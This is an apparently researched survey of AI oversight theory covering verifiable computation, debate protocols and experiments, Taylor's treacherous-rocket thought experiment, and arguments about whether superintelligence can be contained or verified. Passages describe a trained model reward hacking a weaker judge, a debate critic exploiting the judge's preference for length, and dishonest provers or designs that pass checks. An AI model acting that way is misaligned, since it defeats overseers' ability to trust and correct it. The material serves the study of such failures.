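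Kosoy answered that Turing reinforcement learning already does. Suppose that in the evening the agent gives option B a 0.5 probability of paying 1, and by morning it has raised that to 0.7. It observed nothing about option B overnight, but it ran some similar programs and found that most of them output 1. The change would look unexplained to someone who saw only the agent's beliefs about the world, but it is an ordinary update on evidence once its beliefs about programs are included.

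Demski accepted that one can describe such changes as updates on hidden evidence, but wanted a theory that doesn't have to specify that evidence. Logical induction is such a theory, because it permits any way of changing the prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Kosoy objected to using traders as the standard, asking why the agent should care that trades would be profitable if nobody in its actual environment can make them.

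Demski also asked whether a Turing reinforcement learner could imitate any agent that changes its beliefs in this freer way, by running that agent as a program and learning to trust it. Kosoy was fairly sure it could. She conceded that treating every such agent as a black box would make learning slow and require a lot of computation. She suggested hypotheses that use black boxes only for some of their parts.

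Kosoy's answer works well when the new evidence comes from runs on the envelope, because the core can update on each run's result. It works less well for thinking inside the core. A bounded core can't apply its update rule exactly to a rich class of hypotheses, so it has to search for good hypotheses and approximate, and its beliefs may shift just because it has searched for longer. Demski also raised this problem. Kosoy hoped for efficient algorithms with proved regret bounds for a sufficiently rich class, but acknowledged that even for ordinary Bayesian agents such algorithms existed only for poor classes.

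### Theorems and sketches

Kosoy's writings on Turing reinforcement learning, metacognitive agents and the three-part design contain definitions, examples and conjectures, but no proof that a particular agent learns to use its computer well. The proved results concern simpler agents that learn incomplete hypotheses and have no computer. These results are part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents as a basis for AI alignment.

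Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave a regret bound for bandit problems in which each hypothesis allows a set of distributions for every arm. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound after N rounds is proportional to √N. The result left open whether any algorithm could achieve the bound efficiently, and whether the bound would extend to reinforcement learning.

Appel and Kosoy took up the extension by defining a number that measures how hard a class of incomplete hypotheses is to learn, based on the trade-off between earning rewards now and gathering information. They use it to identify the classes for which regret can grow more slowly than some power of T below 1, where T is the number of rounds. One of their applications is reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and an adversary who influences what happens next. The regret after T episodes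 is on the order of H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Their algorithm forms its predictions by imitating a prediction market, much as logical induction does. It is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm could do as well.

An efficient algorithm now exists for one special case. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study an agent that chooses a point x in a ball and then observes an outcome y in another ball. The reward is a known linear function of x and y. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link x to the average outcome, and an adversary controls whatever the equations do not determine.

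The learner keeps an ellipsoidal region of the combinations of choice and average outcome that it considers possible. The region starts small, and the learner picks the x with the best guaranteed reward within it. It plays this x repeatedly and averages the outcomes. If the average is inside the region, the learner has earned about as much as it expected. If the average is outside, the reward may be lower than expected, but the learner enlarges the region to include the new combination. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements is at most roughly proportional to log T.

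In the first version, the learner plays each x for a fixed number of rounds before checking, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). In the improved version, it stops playing x as soon as the outcomes have strayed far enough from the region, and its regret grows as √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret per round from about 0.01 to 0.001. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than constant or logarithmic factors. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from Kosoy and Pathak's notes on the first version.

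Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions, and it is the natural shape for mixtures of finitely many outcomes, such as the possible outputs of a program. (With only two outputs, the simplex is a line segment, which is also a one-dimensional ball.) Finding the best x is hard even if the agent knows the true hypothesis.

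The running example avoids this difficulty because it has only three options, few enough for an ordinary bandit algorithm to learn the best guaranteed reward efficiently. But an agent with an envelope has as many options as there are programs it could run. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which learning to choose well is computationally hard, even though an agent that knew the true hypothesis could easily find the best choice.

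## Checking an answer without repeating the work

Kosoy's three-part design assumes that the outside computer's reports are true, but an agent that rents the computer can't take this for granted. A good record of past reports helps, but it gives little protection against errors on rare kinds of program. The agent can sometimes check the current answer directly. For many computations, checking takes far fewer steps than running the computation, and the agent may be able to recognise a wrong answer even if it could never have predicted the right one.

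### Answers that come with evidence

Checking is easiest for search problems, where the answer is an object with a property that anyone can test. The machine can return the object as a certificate, meaning extra data that lets the receiver check an answer with less work than recomputing it. If the machine reports that the number plate 7614829 is not prime and supplies the factors 271 and 28,099, the agent can confirm this with one multiplication, however long the search took. To show that a 3-SAT formula can be satisfied, the machine can supply a satisfying assignment, which the agent checks by going through the clauses once. A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem, since a simple program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones.

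Often only one of the two possible answers has a certificate. No known type of certificate is short for every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Suppose the program in the running example searches for a satisfying assignment and outputs 1 if it finds one. The machine can then certify a 1 but not a 0. This still helps the agent, because a false 1 leaves it with −0.05, while a false 0 leaves it with 0.55. If the agent takes B only after checking an assignment, it never nets less than 0.55. But the machine's owner could skip the search to save electricity, always report 0, and still collect the fee. The agent's only evidence would be a suspicious lack of 1s.

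### A random test for matrix products

Many computations aren't searches, so their answers have no obvious certificate. One example is multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. If A and B each have n rows and n columns, their product C has n² entries, and the schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each entry. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, that is 10⁹ multiplications in total.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check C. The agent picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and accepts C if they are equal. This requires multiplying a matrix by a list three times (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). Each time takes n² multiplications of numbers, so the whole check takes 3n², or 3 million.

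If C is right, the results always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry dᵢⱼ. Entry i of Dr is dᵢⱼrⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of rⱼ makes this sum zero, so a wrong C passes each check with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes 20 independent checks is at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million, and the agent uses 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

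The agent can save more work by drawing the numbers in r from 1 to 1,000,000. At most one value in a million can then make the sum zero, so a single check gives about the same assurance as 20 did before. One check of a 10,000 by 10,000 product takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. The agent in the running example could do that many, but computing the product itself would take 10¹². The machine must return C before the agent picks r, because an owner who knew r in advance could return a wrong matrix that passes.

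### Two machines and a referee

Unlike Freivalds' test, which relies on the structure of one problem, *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a method for programs in general. The agent sends the same program to two or more machines and is guaranteed to get the right answer if at least one of them is honest, even if it doesn't know which.

Suppose two machines run the program from the running example and report different outputs. The agent asks each for a fingerprint of its complete state after half of the 10¹⁵ steps. The fingerprint is a short string from a hash function, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprints match, the machines first diverged in the second half of the run. If they differ, the machines had already diverged in the first half. The agent then asks for fingerprints at the middle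 of the half where the machines first diverged, and keeps halving in this way. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, about 50 rounds are enough to find a single step before which their states match and after which they differ.

The agent performs that step itself and sees which machine got it wrong. It can do this without the machine's whole memory if the fingerprint comes from a hash tree, which hashes small blocks of memory, then pairs of those hashes, and so on up to a single string. A machine can then prove what one block contains by supplying a few dozen hashes. The honest machine may have to recompute some earlier states to answer the agent's questions. If it keeps the states it has already recomputed, this adds up to at most about one more run, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

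Two machines cost the agent 0.10 per round, so its average falls from 0.75 to 0.70. A single machine that is right 90 per cent of the time gives the same average, so the second machine is worth its fee only if the first is right less often.

If both owners are dishonest and agree on the same false output, no dispute arises and the agent accepts it. The method also needs a deterministic program, because two honest machines must pass through exactly the same states. Neural networks often don't meet this condition, because different graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Verde* (2025) addresses this with a library of common neural-network operations that give bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. Its method narrows a dispute about training or running a language model first to one step and then to one operation within that step.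 Running everything twice at least doubles the computing, but the total overhead stays below a factor of ten.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the idea to judging the quality of a model whose workings nobody can inspect. With two competing provers, one of them honest, a learner can assess the model much more accurately and with much less work than it could alone.

### Proofs from a single machine

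An interactive proof doesn't require an honest machine. A verifier asks one untrusted prover random questions, so the prover can't prepare for them. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990, shows how this can work for a computation of about 10¹⁵ steps.

Let g be a polynomial in 50 variables, none of which appears with a power above 3. The prover claims that S is the sum of g(x₁, …, x₅₀) over all ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. There are 2⁵⁰ such ways, far too many for the agent to add up. The protocol goes as follows:

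1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(x₁), supposedly the sum of g over the other 49 variables.
2. The agent checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S, picks a random number r₁, and asks the prover to show in the same way that g₁(r₁) is the sum with x₁ fixed at r₁.
3. After 50 rounds no variables are left, and the agent calculates g(r₁, …, r₅₀) itself.

If S is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong g₁, because the right one would fail the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so at a random r₁ the wrong polynomial almost certainly gives a wrong value, which the prover must support in the next round. By the end, the prover is claiming a false value of g at a single point, which the agent can see is false. If all the arithmetic is done modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the agent accepts a false S with probability at most about 150/2⁶¹, less than one in 10¹⁶. This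 holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum extended the technique to general computations in 2008. They arrange a computation in layers, each of which uses only the results of the layer before. A version of the sum-check turns a claim about the last layer into a claim about the one before it, and so on back to the input, which the agent already has. The agent's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the size of the layers. The method therefore suits work that many processors could share. It helps little with a program in which each of 10¹⁵ steps needs the result of the one before, because such a program has about as many layers as steps. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum later found a protocol for long computations that use little memory.

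A succinct proof can let the agent check an answer without asking any questions. The prover writes out a long proof in an encoding that spreads any error over many places, then uses a hash tree to make a fingerprint of the proof and publishes it. In Joe Kilian's 1992 version, the agent then asks to see a few random places in the proof. Silvio Micali used a hash of the fingerprint to choose the places instead, so the prover can send everything in one short message. These proofs are secure only against provers with limited computing power, since a powerful enough prover could find a false proof that passes.

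Programmers can now use succinct proofs through a zkVM, a simulated processor that produces a proof along with its output. As *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains, a zkVM records a run as a table with one row per clock cycle and one column per register, and proves that each row follows from the one above by the processor's rules. So the prover's work grows with the length of the run. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) tested two widely used zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, on a standard set of benchmark programs. Running and proving a program took at least ten times as long as ordinary execution, partly because these zkVMs execute instructions strictly one at a time and have to emulate floating-point arithmetic in software.

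Even a tenfold increase would make the proof too expensive for the agent in the running example, because the fee would rise from 0.05 to 0.50 and a perfectly reliable report is worth only 0.20. But anyone can check the same proof, so ten agents facing the same bet could split the fee and pay 0.05 each.

### When only a person can judge the answer

All these methods require an exact definition of a correct answer. No such definition exists for a good legal contract or a sound piece of social science, where the standard is what a careful person would conclude. Theorists model that person as a black box, meaning that a computation can use the person's answers but not the steps that produced them. Standard interactive proofs don't work here because they have to rewrite every step of a computation as a polynomial. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras,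 2023) points out that the main theorems about such proofs are false once the computation can consult a black box.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. One debater, Alice, supports a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. The other, Bob, picks one he thinks is false, and Alice has to break that one down too. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. For example, Alice might submit a long software change, and Bob might object that one function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges, the dispute may narrow to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code. The procedure resembles refereed delegation, with the judge deciding the last step.

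The original theorem about debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how debate can fail without that assumption, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Let x be the product of two secret primes of several hundred digits each, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false. To identify which one, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. He can only guess, and if Alice keeps dividing the range he picks, he will almost certainly end up objecting to a true claim. Such arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments.

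Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob only has to find a step that doesn't follow. If a procedure with access to human judgement can solve a problem in T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps. The number of human judgements stays constant regardless of T, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem assumes that a complete, checkable argument exists, and that the debaters can produce it and predict how a person would judge its steps. Requiring the entire argument gives up the main attraction of the original idea, that the debaters would have to spell out only the disputed part.

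### Arguing with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step narrowing but gives Bob an easier job. Alice again breaks her claim into q smaller ones. Bob only states how likely each is to be true, and Alice picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among the q and neither of them can find it. Bob gives each claim a probability of 1 − 1/q of being true. The claim Alice picks is very likely to be true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q and she earns almost nothing.

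The theorem says that an honest Alice can win if she can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The theorem also says that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low and needs only moderately more computing power. This second result doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true claim but doesn't help Alice establish a false one. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

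*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates a later, stronger protocol with a claim that holds if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be flawed or opposed to it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding one by picking a paper at random, even if he doesn't know where the flaws are. If Alice had said that only 50 did, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance might be only 1 in 50.

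In general, Bob gives each smaller claim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0. If wrong answers to a set of claims would together reverse the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Bob chooses the weights with the smallest total, which is the argument's sensitivity ρ, and picks claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, he picks a claim with a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9; with 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Alice loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit.

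Over d levels of argument, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is one in 1,024, and about 3,000 repetitions would catch the false claim 95 per cent of the time. A complete check would cover 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. Unlike the earlier protocol, this one works for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better on the same argument.

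The protocol would not help with the program in the running example. "All 10¹⁵ steps are correct" is true only if both halves of the run are correct, so each halving has a sensitivity of 2, and after 50 halvings Bob's chance of catching an error is 1 in 2⁵⁰. Refereed delegation succeeds on the same run because the second machine has executed the program and can identify which half contains the error at every halving. Bob's random choice is useful when he can't identify that half, but it works only if the conclusion rests on plenty of independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use formal proofs for mathematical claims, which depend on every step, and debate for less exact claims.

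Debate also needs an honest debater about as capable as the dishonest one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and show how to use a single prover instead in some cases. One such case is a computation whose result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human judgements in it change. They suggest making a task robust in this way by asking several people each question or by rephrasing it. For such computations, the verifier in their most efficient protocol needs on the order of 1/ε judgements, or roughly a hundred if ε is 1 per cent. Their guarantee, like that of succinct proofs, holds only against a prover with limited computing power.

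### Debate in experiments

The theorems assume that the judge decides simple questions correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps real judges, who have prior beliefs. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. The judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

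| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

*Percentage of judges who chose the true statement, from Carro and colleagues. The models received no instructions to hold a particular belief.*

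People improved, but their accuracy of 57.6 per cent is still not far above chance. When a single AI expert argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions, people's accuracy didn't improve at all. Groups of people did best when votes were weighted by confidence, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The models could probably recall many of the facts already, so they had less to gain from a debate.

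*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles whose correct answers could be determined automatically. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no difference. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but any adviser would probably help more when it spots errors better than the judge does and the judge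 checks its objections.

Judging is harder when the judge provides the rewards in training, because the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. When they trained the same model as a critic too, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent.

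The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues expect that a debater will learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict it. None of these three experiments tested the protocols that have guarantees against obfuscated arguments.

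### A rocket that passes its test

In the running example, the agent needs to know only the verified output, because option B's payoff depends on nothing else. But a design or a plan can pass every test the agent has set and still have effects the agent doesn't want.

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent could design the rocket itself, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a rocket that gets there, but they may also fill it with robots that pursue the aliens' aims, in a way that only the aliens would notice.

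In Taylor's formal version, a design is a string of bits. It succeeds if its hash starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. Testing a design for success requires computing one hash, but finding a successful design by trial and error takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. The agent has no information about which strings succeed, while the aliens know two that do, one treacherous and one harmless. They send the treacherous one, and the agent checks its hash for the zeros and uses it.

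In this version the agent can see the flaw by reading the first bit. It accepts the rocket anyway, because the aliens withhold the harmless design and it prefers a treacherous rocket to none. An agent that could commit in advance to refusing treacherous designs might get the harmless one. But Taylor's agents follow causal decision theory, so the agent takes the best design it has once the message arrives. With a real rocket, the agent would also have to think of each kind of treachery before it could test for it.

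Taylor finds the agent's position strange. The aliens exist only as a computation the agent is running, so everything they know is somewhere in that computation. If the agent could extract that knowledge, it would have both strings, could ignore the aliens' message, and would choose the harmless rocket. She suggests designing reasoners that learn from every logical fact that any part of them computes. Logical inductors don't do this, because a trader may have computed a fact that reaches the market only through the trader's orders.

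This is a version of informed oversight, a problem Christiano raised about training AI systems. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer who rewards an agent for its actions and wants it to do what the overseer values. This works if the agent can't foresee any error in the overseer's evaluation, because seeking reward and doing what the overseer values then look the same to the agent. That condition is hard to meet even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent, since the agent may know something about how it produced an action that the action doesn't reveal. One proposed remedy lets the overseer see the agent's reasoning as well as the result. According to another page titled *Informed oversight*, the overseer then has to understand something about how the agent's mind works.

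*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes larger penalties for flaws that the overseer is less likely to detect. If treachery gains the agent 1 and the overseer notices it once in a thousand times, a penalty of more than 1,000 makes treachery a losing choice on average. But the overseer must almost never raise a false alarm. With a penalty of 1,000, an honest agent wrongly accused once in 10,000 times would lose 0.1 on average.

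The replies to Taylor's post mostly concern how much computation it would take to extract the knowledge. One participant defended treating a poorly understood algorithm as hostile, because a bounded agent might need on the order of 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem exactly, while the algorithm gets close in about n² steps, with a small bias that the agent can't measure. Another reply was that the agent must have some reason to believe the algorithm is nearly right, and that this reason should let it learn the facts the algorithm relies on. The answer was that learning them might take an unreasonable amount of time too. Another participant thought that an inductor could probably extract everything its parts know, but that this would conflict with making it run fast.

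Taylor identified one way extraction might be impossible in principle. The most efficient way to reason about some questions might be to simulate agents with other aims, and asking those agents might be the only way to get their conclusions. Christiano later simplified the issue in *Open question* by asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a part with aims of its own. His intuition was that it could not, because if such a part reasons its way to deciding to predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning and just predict well. He did not consider this a proof, and thought it would be even more interesting if the intuition were wrong.

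## What an overseer can know about a system it cannot predict

Someone overseeing an AI system is in much the same position as the agent in the running example. The overseer may have the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, just as the agent has the program's source code. But nobody can tell what the system will do in a long task by looking at the weights, or work through the computation by hand. Several researchers have argued that oversight must fail because the behaviour of a powerful enough system is undecidable or computationally irreducible.

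### What the impossibility theorems prove

Most of these arguments rest on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property concerning what it computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem applies to properties such as whether a program ever prints the word "launch", but not to features of the program's text, such as its length.

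The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "launch". For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T without showing its output and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word if and only if T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same construction to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). Their program runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then harms people, so it does harm exactly if T halts. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. They then assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. From this they conclude that nobody can compute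 a containment strategy, meaning one that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to language models in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They imagine an AI agent that simulates a Turing machine in the background. The agent's outputs settle down if the machine halts and keep changing if it doesn't, so no procedure can decide for every agent whether its outputs will settle down. They infer that nobody can decide this for any language-model agent, and that steering an AI system is impossible for the same reason. In the journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), they claim to prove that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable.

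Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to finite machines and to systems that rewrite themselves. For finite machines, he uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no procedure can certify a safety property across all finite hardware. An exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite machine has the property, but in the worst case this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory bounded by a power of the input's length. He adds that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no subexponential method of verification, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. A method can be subexponential without being polynomial, as the best known methods for factoring large whole numbers are.

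His theorem about self-modification concerns a rule that turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next step will leave its safety status unchanged. He concludes that even if an overseer knows a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after the next step. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, and an overseer who knows that a program is safe can predict this. The theorem holds in this case only because no procedure can decide for every program whether it was safe to begin with.

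Another of his theorems is about checkers that test a system on a finite set of inputs, chosen by a known rule, and approve it if it behaves well on all of them. Every such checker approves some system that behaves badly on all other inputs.

### From every system to this one

Each of these theorems rules out a procedure that is right about every system, but an overseer needs to know about only one. For any single system, either a procedure that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The overseer has to find out which one, and the theorems do not prove that this is impossible for that particular system. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can contain a powerful AI system, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

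Mathematicians can't use the standard axioms of mathematics to prove that certain individual programs are safe. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in those axioms and does harm if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no one can prove that consistency from the axioms themselves. An overseer therefore can't prove from them that the program is safe, but can still decline to run it.

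An overseer who runs only programs that someone has shown to be safe will reject many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues count this as a failure of containment, because their definition requires containment to let every harmless program act. They also considered and rejected limiting AI to programs that people can verify. Formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not do so within such limits. They may be right, but computability theory does not settle how useful restricted systems would be.

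An overseer can also steer some systems it cannot predict. Suppose an engineer oversees the agent whose outputs settle down only if a hidden Turing machine halts. The engineer can add a rule that after one hour the agent repeats its last output forever. The outputs then always settle down, and the engineer never has to learn whether the machine would have halted.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to show that every truly autonomous system is unpredictable. In his proof, he chooses the agent's internal rule so that the agent imitates a universal computer. This shows that some autonomous agents can carry out any computation, but an overseer's system already has its own rule, which may not allow this. His definition of irreducibility is also flawed, because it requires the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the output to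 be close to the number of steps in the run. The process itself is a program that does this, and its length is fixed, so no process with long runs can meet the definition.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations, while one as powerful needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The dilemma applies to a supervisor that has to certify everything a system might ever do, but a weak supervisor can still check a particular answer from a far stronger system by using a certificate or an interactive proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorems don't show that any particular system is unsafe, and he calls whether one is unsafe an empirical question.

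### Machines built to stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and recommends building systems to which it doesn't apply. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, and a program can judge whether any given output is acceptable, one can check the network's output for all 2ᴸ inputs. The problem is therefore decidable, but checking every input is seldom practical. An input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms.

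Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output as it appears. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a standard one that the judge accepts. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, even if nobody understands the network. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

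The guarantee can fail when an AI agent calls a language model in a loop, because the loop may continue indefinitely even though each call halts. A judge that examines one output at a time may also approve every step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example with a global counter. They also suggest giving the agent the goal R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that eventually exceeds any reward as the time t increases. This second method works only if the system actually pursues that goal, whereas a counter that runs outside the system and cuts off its computing power does not depend on which goal the system pursues.

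Gumbau Mezquita replies that a certificate for one finite machine gives the overseer no information about its successor after self-modification. The overseer can check each new version, as long as the system waits for the verdict. A new version that starts work at once acts without a certificate until the check is finished. Melo and colleagues claim only that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, not that it makes the system aligned.

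A time limit helps in a similar way. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever do harm, but an overseer can find out whether a program will do harm within a million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps. The overseer may still need the full run, because the time hierarchy theorem implies that no much faster method is right about every program.

Predictions about the world have limits of their own. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small measurement error ε grows roughly as e^(λt). Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the time for which a forecast stays within a tolerance δ as

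T = (1/λ) · log(δ / Cε),

where C is a constant. Measuring ten times as precisely adds only about 2.3/λ to this time. Ganguly argues that no agent can compute how far ahead its own predictions will hold in every such environment. Here too, the claim is about all environments, and someone who has measured λ for one of them can use the formula to estimate when to stop relying on a forecast.

### What stays hard for finite systems

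For machines that always halt, the obstacle is the amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects the main results. One is that verifying even simple properties of a network of ReLU units is NP-complete, which makes it about as hard as 3-SAT. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.) Yao (2025) states in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, even if the policy may make some errors.

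These results show that the overseer's problem is asymmetric in the same way as the search for a satisfying assignment. Running a system on one bad input proves that it can misbehave, but no known method gives a short proof for every system that has no such input.

According to Großmann, verification is EXPSPACE-complete for one simplified class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method, whereas NP-completeness would do so only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

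These are all worst-case results. Großmann notes that they do not make every restricted system or every property hard to verify. A designer can choose a system with verification in mind, and the hardest networks in a class may be very different from the ones people train. But the results mean that an overseer can't count on a general tool to verify any network quickly.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

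An overseer who can't predict a system's actions may still be able to predict their outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write realistic characters much more intelligent than himself. Someone who could predict every move of a strong chess engine could play as well as the engine. A weaker player can't do this but can be almost sure of losing. Elo ratings express this confidence as a number. A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 0.91 points per game on average, counting a draw as half a point, and this figure is calculated from the ratings alone.

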